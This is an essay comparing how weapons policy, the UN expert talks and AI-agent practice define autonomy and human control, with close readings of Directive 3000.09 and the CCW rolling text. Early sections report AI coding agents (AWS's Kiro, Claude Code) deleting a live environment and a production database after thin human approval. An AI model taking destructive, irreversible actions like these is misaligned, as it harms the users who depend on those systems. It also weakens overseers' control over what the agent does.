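# Who counts as deciding: definitions of autonomy in weapons policy, EU law, driving and aviation

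## Decisions, automation and the human loop

Weapons policy, product law, traffic law and aviation rules all cover machines that do what people used to do, and each must distinguish between a machine acting on its own and a person deciding. They do this with terms like "autonomous", "human in the loop", "human oversight", "driver" and "pilot in command". Different professions developed these terms with different accidents in mind, and the terms are not equivalent. Some apply to a single act, some to a role, and others to how carefully a person reviewed what the machine proposed.

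The same difficulty arises in office work. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let an AI coding tool called Kiro change a live system. Kiro is an agent, a large language model with tools and a goal that chooses and carries out a series of steps itself. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* includes both this account and Amazon's reply that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action" and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

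Someone apparently said yes to Kiro, but it is less clear what they agreed to. *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), a column on the dispute, reports a company spokesperson's view that the mistake was the engineer's misreading of their own access rights, which the agent shared, rather than the approval. AWS would not tell the columnist what Kiro had asked or how the engineer had answered. The columnist guesses that the question was vague, something about making the environment cleaner and faster. The guess is useful because someone who means to approve tidying up can, with the same click, approve deleting everything.

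Software proposes an action, a person presses "approve", and the action goes wrong. The software chose the action, the engineer agreed to it, and whoever configured the engineer's role gave it more power than the engineer realised, so it is unclear who decided. Amazon publicly blamed the role's configuration, calling the incident "user error", not AI, and saying it could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the explanation has some merit, since a narrower role would have blocked the deletion whatever anyone clicked. However, Amazon leaves out the fact that with most developer tools a person has to come up with the idea of deleting the environment.

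GeekWire described the underlying question as who, or what, is responsible when something goes wrong. A company and a newspaper can leave that unsettled, but a rulebook can't, because legal consequences depend on the answer. If the engineer decided, the engineer had a duty to look before clicking and is probably to blame. If the software decided, attention shifts to the firm that built it and the firm that gave it access to a live system. Sometimes permission to deploy also depends on the answer. The US weapons directive, for instance, classifies weapons partly by whether, once activated, they select and engage targets (choose a target and apply force to it) without further human input. Counting any click as a human decision also creates an incentive problem, because a manufacturer can then meet the rule by adding a button.

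### Automation and autonomy

People use "automation" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion. In a 2003 chapter titled *Automation*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. The word "independently" brings this definition closer to autonomy, which is a system's capacity or permission to act without human input. In its plain sense, automation is a machine carrying out a function that a person would otherwise perform.

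An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and security website, argues that autonomy in this sense concerns only a machine's relationship to a human controller, not its intelligence. It also describes a rival usage, in which "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" mark increasing complexity. On this scale, trip wires, mines, toasters and old mechanical thermostats are automatic, while programmable thermostats and self-driving cars are automated. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves in ways nobody could have predicted from their code.

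The land mine shows how autonomy as complexity conflicts with autonomy as independence from a human controller. A mine is among the simplest of machines, but nobody approves its explosion, so in relation to a human controller it is about as autonomous as a machine can get. Just Security, a law and policy site, treats the type of function a machine performs as a third dimension, separate from complexity and human control. This seems right, because a toaster and a mine are both simple and both act without human approval, yet no sensible rulebook would treat them alike.

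Automation and autonomy can also vary independently within one product. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has settings for when and how often it must check back with its user, and that some programmers prefer fewer checks because this saves time. With fewer checks, the agent does the same work as before, so its automation is unchanged, but it has more autonomy because it has permission to continue without asking.

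### Levels and functions

The best-known attempt to grade all this comes from undersea engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying remote-controlled underwater vehicles, especially their sensors and manipulator arms, and how much of the work a computer might take over from the person at the controls. Their ten levels, in the condensed form that later writers use, run roughly as follows:

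1. The computer offers no help and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and must then inform the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
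10. It decides and acts on its own, ignoring the person.

The approval button is level five. Engineers later wrote similar scales for cars, and researchers have proposed them for language-model agents. Shneiderman (2020) reports in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that Sheridan said people took the levels more seriously than he had expected. Shneiderman objects that a single scale assumes more automation must mean less human control. He would rather put the two on separate axes and have designers aim for a lot of both.

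Another weakness of the ladder is that it treats a task as a single unit. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying that action out. Each function can have its own level. A cockpit "pull up!" alarm suggests one action, which puts it at level four for selection, but the pilot still has to move the controls.

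*Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes a more lopsided example, an executive coaching system called REsCUE. The system detects unusual moments in the client's nonverbal behaviour without the coach's help, and its designers put it at level ten for both acquiring and analysing information. The coach then interprets the cue and may ask another question, which is level one for both selecting and carrying out an action. Averaging the four levels gives 5.5, close to the approval button, although REsCUE works very differently. Its designers used the four functions to explain why two of them should stay with a person, although Shneiderman thinks the functions still suggest that full automation is the goal.

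A single level can also hide where things went wrong. In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The move used Terraform, which builds and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file". Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began building it all again. He stopped the build, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, then copied the old state file across and pointed the agent to it for comparison.

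The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then said it would run Terraform's destroy command, explaining that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. This "looked logical" to him, and he let it run. The command deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of student submissions, and its automated backups. AWS support found a copy he could not see and restored it after 24 hours.

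On the ten-level ladder this is about six or seven, since the agent reported what it was doing and the user could have stopped it. That rating is accurate but not very informative. Grigorev did consider which action to take, and the choice was reasonable for the duplicates alone. The cause of the damage came earlier, in the information, when one list of resources replaced another and changed what the same command would do.

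He blames himself for delegating the commands at all, and he now reviews every plan and runs every command himself. Of the four functions, he took back selection and execution, but he can still let software draft plans. After the Kiro outage, Amazon instead required peer review for access to production systems, which adds a second human reviewer.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most public argument about autonomy describes people as in, on or out of a loop, rather than using levels or functions. CNAS (2015), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the plainest definitions. With a human in the loop, the machine acts, then stops and waits for the person to take a positive action. With a human on the loop, the machine doesn't wait, but the person can step in and stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and the person cannot intervene. Kiro's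 default setting puts the engineer in the loop, and Grigorev was on the loop when watching the destroy command run.

Writers define "out of the loop" differently. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on the US military's use of AI, uses it to mean that humans are altogether absent from the process. That is a much stronger condition than being unable to intervene. Someone who launches a device and cannot call it back is out of the loop by the CNAS definition, but is hardly absent from the process, because they started it. When comparing rulebooks, it is safest to count a person as out of the loop if they have no part once the system is running, and to ask separately what they did before.

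Even with the definitions fixed, "in the loop" is unclear unless the speaker says which loop. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, points out that the word "loop" can cover anything from high-level strategic decisions to real-time operational tasks, and that many people who say "in the loop" never specify. Someone could truthfully call Grigorev's whole episode "human in the loop", although his role varied from step to step. He was in the loop for the project as a whole, having overruled the agent's advice to keep the two sites' infrastructure separate (he wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month). He was also in the loop for the clean-up, which he ordered, and on the loop for the destroy command. He was nominally on the loop for the swap of the state file, but effectively out of it because he never saw the swap.

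The phrase "human in the loop" also leaves open when the person is involved. IEEE's *Human In The Loop* explains that in machine learning it typically refers to people who label or review material during a model's training, evaluation or active operation. Someone who labelled examples months before a system went into service was therefore in a loop, but has no say over what the system does today. *Principles into Practice* also lists "after-the-loop" arrangements, where people review an operation once it is over, which may improve the next operation but is too late to stop the one under review.

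A person may also be in the right position to intervene but unable to do so. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* argues that many systems run too fast and at too great a scale for anyone to challenge them in time, and that remote supervision adds network delays and missing information. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, examine the ethical assumptions behind all such phrases, including the newer "human-in-command". DiNapoli would drop the loop picture altogether, because it helped with simpler, linear systems but for complex ones mostly reassures people that a human is ultimately accountable. This goes a little far. The phrases do indicate whether the machine waits for a person, though they tend to mislead when people treat that as the whole answer.

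### Three questions

The phrase "human in the loop" does not specify which act is the decision, when a person must be involved, or how good that involvement must be. Every definition of autonomy or human control settles these three points, explicitly or by default.

With an old mechanical thermostat, it is easy to say what the decision is, when a person is involved and how well they need to understand it. The decision is the choice of temperature. One could also call each switching of the boiler a decision, but nobody needs to know who made it, because it follows from the setting and the temperature of the room. The person is involved once, when they set the dial, and the device may then run all winter without them. They need to know roughly what the number means, and a mistake gives them an uncomfortable evening. A learning thermostat changes only the first two answers. It works out the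 setting from the household's past behaviour, so the machine chooses the temperature and the person may never set the dial.

The approval button is a harder case in every respect. The decision might be the click, the software's selection of this action over others, or the earlier grant of permissions that made the action possible. Amazon and its critics disagree over Kiro largely because they pick different ones. The moment of decision seems to fall after the software selects an action and before it carries it out, but if the real choice was the grant of permissions, it was made before the button appeared.

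The approval button sets no standard for the quality of a person's review. It registers the same click whether the person has read every line of the proposal or just wants to finish work. A stricter rule would have to specify what the person must understand, how long they must have to review the proposal, and whether they can refuse without repercussions. Amazon has not disclosed what the agent asked, so nobody outside the company can say whether the Kiro engineer would have met such a rule.

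## Selecting a target: the US weapons directive

US weapons policy counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects its own targets, even when a person is watching the whole time. A machine can do nearly everything else without the weapon counting as autonomous, as long as a person picks the target. The rule comes from Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter signed as deputy secretary of defense in November 2012 and Kathleen Hicks reissued in the same post in January 2023. The current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is internal policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite it or waive parts of it, but it binds everyone from the offices that buy weapons to the commanders who use them.

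### What the glossary defines

The glossary counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It doesn't define "activation", which here means switching the weapon on for a task. Because of the word "further", a weapon still counts as autonomous if people planned the mission, chose the area and launched it, as long as nobody has to do anything more before it picks a target.

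An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon with a human on the loop therefore still counts as autonomous. The definition concerns only the weapon's design. It covers a weapon with a working stop control even if the operator is looking elsewhere, and it sets no minimum time for the operator to react.

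A semi-autonomous weapon system is designed to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The machine may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire, and steer the munition on its final approach, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to attack. A machine can therefore determine when a strike happens without being autonomous in the department's sense.

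For example, a pilot may select an enemy aircraft and fire a "fire and forget" homing missile at it. The missile flies towards the aircraft, switches on its seeker (the sensor that finds the target) and homes in on what the seeker detects, with no further input from the pilot. In the usual loop vocabulary, which describes who can act at a given moment, the pilot is out of the loop after launch. The directive still classes the missile as semi-autonomous because its categories depend on who selected the target, and the pilot did that before firing.

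The missile can't distinguish the aircraft the pilot meant from another one nearby. The glossary therefore relies on tactics, techniques and procedures that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are inside the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area where it can detect a target, when it switches on. So even in this standard case, whether the missile hits the target the pilot chose depends partly on careful aiming. It would be hard to call the same missile semi-autonomous if a pilot fired it into empty sky hoping that a target would appear.

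A specific target group has to be discrete, such as a particular flight of aircraft, tank formation or flotilla. A general class or type of target, such as a model of tank, doesn't qualify. An operator can therefore select "the column on that road" but not "any tank of this model". Because the operator has selected the whole column, the machine can apparently choose which tank to hit and in what order. The glossary doesn't limit the size of a group or how long a selection stays valid.

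The original version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined target selection as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged". The 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target "for engagement". A determination is a decision, but identification can mean just recognising something, which semi-autonomous weapons are allowed to do with potential targets by themselves. Only the words "for engagement" now distinguish choosing to attack a tank from spotting one. They are probably enough, but the older wording was clearer.

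The 2023 version also replaced "human operator" with "operator". Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, objected to the deletion. The deletion currently changes nothing, because the glossary still defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". But only that definition now excludes software, which the word "human" ruled out in the 2012 version. If a later revision widened the definition to include software, a weapon that took its targets from another program would become semi-autonomous, even if the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons stayed the same.

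The directive's stated purpose is to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Whether a strike was an error therefore depends on what they intended. An error is easy to identify with a semi-autonomous weapon, for example when the operator chose one truck and the missile hit another. With an autonomous weapon, nobody chose a particular truck, so the strike has to be compared with a broader intention, such as destroying military trucks in a certain valley before noon. A strike can match that intention and still hit a truck the commander would have spared if they had seen it.

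### No rule that a human must be in the loop

The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. Instead, a weapon's design must leave its commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, and the department says the appropriate level depends on the circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that this judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't mean manual control. A person can assess the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon, and then leave it to operate autonomously.

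Pentagon officials don't always describe their policy this way. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, quotes a department official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and if it did, its long procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets would have little point. Perhaps the official only meant that a person always launches the weapon. That may well be true, but a land mine also has a human in the loop in that sense, because someone laid it.

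Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that handled the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to the trade news site Breaking Defense.

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the time. The controls must also be understandable to trained operators, show the state of the system, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The limits on time and area give people much of the control over an autonomous weapon that they have over a semi-autonomous one by selecting its target, because a commander can still decide where and when the weapon engages.

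### The senior review

The practical consequence of the word "autonomous" is a review by some of the department's most senior officials. Many weapons never reach it. The directive includes a flow chart with four questions, and a yes to any of them sends the weapon through the ordinary acquisition process instead:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or do its developers intend it only for semi-autonomous use?
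2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people), in order to defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers?
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only materiel, in order to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against materiel?

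A weapon that fits none of the four exempt categories needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. A working group of officials, lawyers and testers supports both reviews.

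Formal development of a major programme begins at "Milestone B", a standard checkpoint in US defence purchasing. For other programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so a team can build and try out an autonomous weapon for some time before it needs the second approval.

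Before development, the officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target, and minimises failures. There must also be a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that operators are trained, that the system has been tested under realistic conditions, including an adversary's countermeasures, that changes in the environment or the data are monitored, and that the legal review is complete. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

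If the weapon uses AI, the officials must also verify that it is consistent with the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a 2022 programme of work. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found 29 of the programme's 64 efforts incomplete as of April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of ten authorised posts as of February. Officials therefore have to check AI weapons against an unfinished programme, although they can still apply the ethical principles that the directive prints in full.

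The exemption for defending ships and bases makes sense because nobody can approve each interception when dozens of missiles arrive within a minute, and the crew would rather the system fired. The targets are missiles and drones, the crew is present, and an operator can shut the system off. However, the directive therefore requires the least scrutiny from senior officials in some of the cases where an operator has the least time to think. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels is harder to justify on these grounds. It was new in 2023, it protects machines instead of people, and it doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or overwhelming.

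Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's other requirements, including testing, operator training and legal review. A later version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. The directive doesn't specify how much an algorithm has to change to be substantially different, which matters for software that engineers may update every few weeks.

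In cases of urgent military need, any one of the four officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The 2012 text had the officials request this together, and it did not let them waive the legal review. The 2023 text drops the exception for legal review, but a separate clause still obliges the military services to review the legality of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they acquire, and the waiver doesn't extend to that clause.

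A second official quoted in a Department of Defense news item on the reissue called it "a clarification, not a major change". That is mostly fair for the definitions, but less so for the approval rules, which gained an exemption and a looser waiver and lost a rule about radio contact. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not start selecting their own targets if communications failed. A drone designed to do so would still need senior review today, because it would have an autonomous mode. But the old rule also covered weapons that might do so by accident, and now only the general requirement to minimise failures covers them.

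It isn't publicly clear how many weapons, if any, have passed the senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, infers from the directive that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapons, and found no reports to the contrary. The inference is weak, because the directive sets out how such weapons can be approved but doesn't list any approvals. Congress should know more, since the department must send it an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

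### What the directive leaves out

The directive excludes several things by name, whatever their degree of autonomy:

- autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example with a laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- systems that are not weapon systems

A mine might fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, depending on whether reacting to pressure counts as selecting a target. The directive excludes mines, so the department does not have to decide.

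The cyberspace exclusion is the largest. The directive covers non-kinetic force, such as an autonomous jammer, but it doesn't cover a program that breaks into networks, picks out a power station's control system and disables it, no matter how many choices the program makes along the way. Such a program could do more damage than many of the drones that need three signatures. A language-model agent would need only a computer for this kind of military task, so the directive offers little guidance on the agents that people now worry about most.

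The directive also leaves out systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover software that only recommends targets. Some people therefore propose counting targeting software as a weapon.

### Three hard cases

The Harpy is an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that detects enemy radar transmitters and destroys them by flying into them. It is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security, and that seems right for its normal use. The operator sends the drone to an area, where it attacks a radar it finds. The operator has chosen only a class of targets, enemy radars, and not a specific group, so the drone makes the selection. Autonomous weapons are therefore older than the AI systems people now associate with them.

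The same drone could be classified differently depending on how it is used. Suppose intelligence officers have located one radar, the operator selects it, and the launch is planned so that no other radar will be within range of the Harpy's sensor. This use is much like that of the homing missile, and a lawyer could reasonably call it semi-autonomous.

The Altius 600 and 700 are drones made by Anduril, an American defence company. Anduril's software lets them recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm. The company has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. However, Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage. If so, the drones are able to carry out the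 whole attack but operate as semi-autonomous weapons because their makers and users restrict them.

The Altius also shows why the definition of "target selection" matters. The drone finds a vehicle and proposes it as a target, and the operator presses yes. Under the 2012 definition, the operator clearly selected the target by determining that the drone should attack it. Under the 2023 definition, one could argue that the drone identified the target and the operator merely agreed. The directive allows machines to cue potential targets to operators, which suggests that pressing yes is enough to count as selecting the target, but the system's classification then depends entirely on that approval.

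The hardest case is a hypothetical one in which aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks and a brigade launches a drone swarm at it twenty minutes later. The glossary lists a particular formation of tanks as an example of a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous at launch. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered to take cover. According to Just Security, it is uncertain whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even within the original search area, and doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment. It would also be unclear how to hold the commander responsible if the swarm's attack then violated the laws of war.

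The answer depends on what the commander selected. If the commander selected those particular vehicles, they remain selected wherever they go, and the swarm can pursue them as long as it can tell them apart from other tanks. If the commander selected the formation, the selected target no longer exists. In practice, a swarm that recognises tanks by their shape probably can't tell which ones were in the formation. It would be attacking tanks of a certain type within a certain area, and under the glossary a type of target is not a specific group. On this reading, the weapon became autonomous in mid-flight because of the enemy's actions.

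That is an odd result for a classification that officials apply before development and again before fielding. The rule about time and area helps a little. A commander who expects tanks to move can set a short time limit, after which the swarm has to stop or contact an operator. But the directive doesn't require the limit to be short enough that the formation is still together when it expires, and the swarm can't contact an operator if its radio link is jammed.

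### The machine or its use

These cases raise the question of whether autonomy is a property of a weapon or of how people use it. The glossary defines autonomous weapons by capability, as those that *can* select and engage targets by themselves, but semi-autonomous weapons by purpose, as those *intended* to engage only selected targets. A single weapon can meet both definitions, and the Altius may be an example.

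The rules on senior review classify a weapon by its intended purpose. A weapon is exempt as semi-autonomous if it has no mode in which its developers intend it to function autonomously, even if the hardware could do so. Under the directive, commanders must get specific approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon for anything outside the exempt uses.

If capability were the only test, it would cover weapons that hardly anyone considers autonomous. A homing missile, for instance, will chase whatever its seeker picks up, so in the barest sense it can choose its own target. But a weapon's purpose is difficult to check from outside, and an order or a software setting can change it quickly. Taking apart a Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, might show what it can do but not how people used it in Libya. A 2021 UN report described its use there against convoys and retreating forces without a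 data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputed that conclusion and describes the drone's strikes as fully under an operator's control.

Under the US definitions, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on both the weapon and how it is used. Commanders can apply these definitions because they can see the orders and the settings. Outsiders trying to classify a weapon would need the same information, so the definitions are much less useful to them.

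### The order to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year, to keep up with AI capabilities. Gallego (2026), a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which makes the deadline 3 September 2026.

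The memorandum doesn't define autonomous weapons or specify which definitions should change. It requires the update to respect the chain of command and to fit a general policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That describes a person on the loop more than one in the loop, so an operator-supervised autonomous weapon could easily meet the requirement.

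In a letter a week later, Gallego asked what the department would do to limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first, though he also thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law, which a Senate bill would partly do. The best argument for a yearly review came from Senator Mike Rounds, who told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated six months after it is written. The disadvantage is that a weapon can take years to develop, so the definitions may change between its first approval and its second.

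A search on 6 December 2026 found no revised directive, and no report that the Pentagon had issued one or missed the deadline. An unpublished revision could still exist. By law the secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, but that notice isn't a public announcement. A Congressional Research Service (2026) primer from March gives January 2023 as the most recent update, and the 2023 definitions remain the latest public ones.

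The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to put its drone programmes under a single headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The directive applies to all combatant commands, so the new command will have to classify its weapons by the definitions then in force.

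## Acting without intervention: how other states and the UN talks define autonomous weapons

The US definitions bind only the US military. The closest thing to an international definition is a text that a group of government experts agreed on in Geneva in September 2026. Like the Pentagon, the group treats a weapon as autonomous if it picks its own targets. But its members argued at length over what picking a target involves, and some have at other times defined autonomy so strictly that hardly any weapon would qualify.

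### The expert group

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that limits weapons which cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention's members have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) since 2014. In 2023 they told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, but left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. Observers such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, can speak but can't block a text.

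The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round of talks. One paragraph gives what the group calls a "characterisation" of the weapons under discussion. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, machine-made transcript of the final session's first morning, Pakistan's delegate points out that this paragraph doesn't ban or permit anything, so its wording needn't be watertight. Delegates still argued over the wording because any later rule would apply only to the weapons the paragraph covers.

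### The December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of technology with at least one weapon. The system must be able to identify a target, select it and engage it, all "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks".

The draft doesn't define the three verbs. In their ordinary sense, to identify is to work out what an object is (for example, that a warm shape is a tank), to select is to choose it as the target, and to engage is to use force against it. The closing phrase concerns when a person acts. Someone who plans the mission and launches the weapon hasn't intervened in the execution of the tasks, but someone who approves each target has. A person who watches with a stop button and never presses it presumably hasn't intervened either, so having a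 human on the loop doesn't take a weapon out of the category.

Three subparagraphs follow. Under subparagraph A, a system still counts if a human operator has set the parameters of the target. For example, an operator might tell a drone to attack any tank of a certain model in a certain valley. Without subparagraph A, the drone's manufacturer could argue that the operator had selected the target by giving that instruction. Subparagraph B keeps a system in the category even when people use it only to injure people or damage objects. Subparagraph C allows states to change the characterisation later and exclude certain types of system.

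The chair added subparagraph A partly to make up for putting "identify" back into the list of functions. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers thought this change narrowed the text too much for the new subparagraph to repair. Norway later called the change a big concession. In an earlier version, identification had been an alternative, so a weapon could qualify without it. The new text joined all three verbs with "and", so a weapon had to perform every function itself. Italy and France were content with this, and France noted that a system falls outside the text if a person does the targeting.

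Joining the criteria with "and" can exclude crude weapons from the definition. A gun that fires at anything warm selects and engages targets, but one could argue that it never identifies them. South Africa inadvertently made this problem clearer when it proposed that a system should have to "positively identify" its target to meet the definition. Norway replied that weapons should be able to do this, but that a weapon that can't is even more worrying, and the proposal would have left it out.

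### Which parts belong to the weapon

The word "functionally" led to disagreement over which components count as part of a weapon system. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, explains that functional integration limited the system to technology the weapon needs to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station isn't part of the weapon.

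Israel's delegate read the word "functionally" the other way, fearing that it would cover outside sources of information merely because a weapon used them, and proposed "integral" components instead. The United States wanted the text to say that the system as a whole, rather than its separate parts, performs the functions. Russia, by contrast, wanted to ensure that the text covered systems whose sensors, command software and weapons are in separate units. India worried about the effect on civilian research, because most of these components have more peaceful uses than military ones.

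The chair solved this by writing that the components operate together, which he said meant the same thing. EJIL: Talk! doubts this, with good reason. In a network of sensors, analysis software and weapons, one drone may spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere may check it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. The next attack may use different parts. All of them operate together, but nobody could have listed the parts of "the weapon" beforehand. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a legal review of new weapons. Under the chair's wording, equipment that merely might contribute to an attack could need that review too. It isn't clear that the states intended this.

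### Whether the weapon has to kill

The group's mandate uses the word "lethal", but Austria and Denmark pointed out that the laws of war have no category of lethal weapons. The December draft dealt with the word only in subparagraph B. The United States, India and Israel wanted the opening sentence to mention lethal force. Russia wanted it to mention causing death to a person, because otherwise the text would also cover attacks that damaged only infrastructure. China wanted the text to cover only systems designed to kill people.

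Norway objected that under Russia's wording, nobody could classify a weapon until it had fired and someone had seen the result. It also argued that a designer's intention is hard to prove, because most weapons are built for a physical effect that people can use for various purposes. The designers of an anti-tank drone could truthfully say they built it to destroy vehicles, even though it would also kill the crew.

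By the second morning the chair had put "with lethal force" into his draft. According to the United Nations transcript for 1 September, Belgium warned that the phrase might exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. Several European states and Canada preferred "force" alone.

### A class of targets or a chosen target

The longest dispute was over subparagraph A, which by the summer had a second sentence. The first sentence still included a system in the category when a human being "determines a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The second excluded a system when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack had determined "the specific target or group of targets". The chair proposed adding "specific" before "group" as well.

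This was meant to exclude ordinary homing missiles, but Pakistan saw that the second sentence could cancel the first. Soldiers usually define a group of targets by its characteristics. If "all tanks in this district" counts as a specific group, then a person has determined the target and almost no weapons fit the definition. This reading would also exclude the weapon that worried Pakistan most, a munition that is sent against a category of objects over a wide area for a long time and itself selects what to hit.

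The ICRC wanted the phrase "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to pick out each object even if the objects stood together. Austria, Switzerland and Norway agreed. The chair had deliberately avoided that word order because it would have treated every member of the group as an individual target. China asked him to delete the first sentence, arguing that it might classify ordinary missiles as autonomous weapons.

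The next day, Norway applied the sentences to examples. An enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. A convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, even if nobody has singled out each tank. But Norway thought the weapon would stay in the category if an operator picked enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield, because being enemy combatants doesn't make them a group. That seems strange, since this operator has made three individual choices, more than the operator in the convoy example made.

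Just before the group adopted its report, the chair recorded how the group understood the phrase "specific group". According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, it means a group that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class and the system works out which members to attack, the system remains in the category of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon draws a very similar line between a tank formation and a model of tank.

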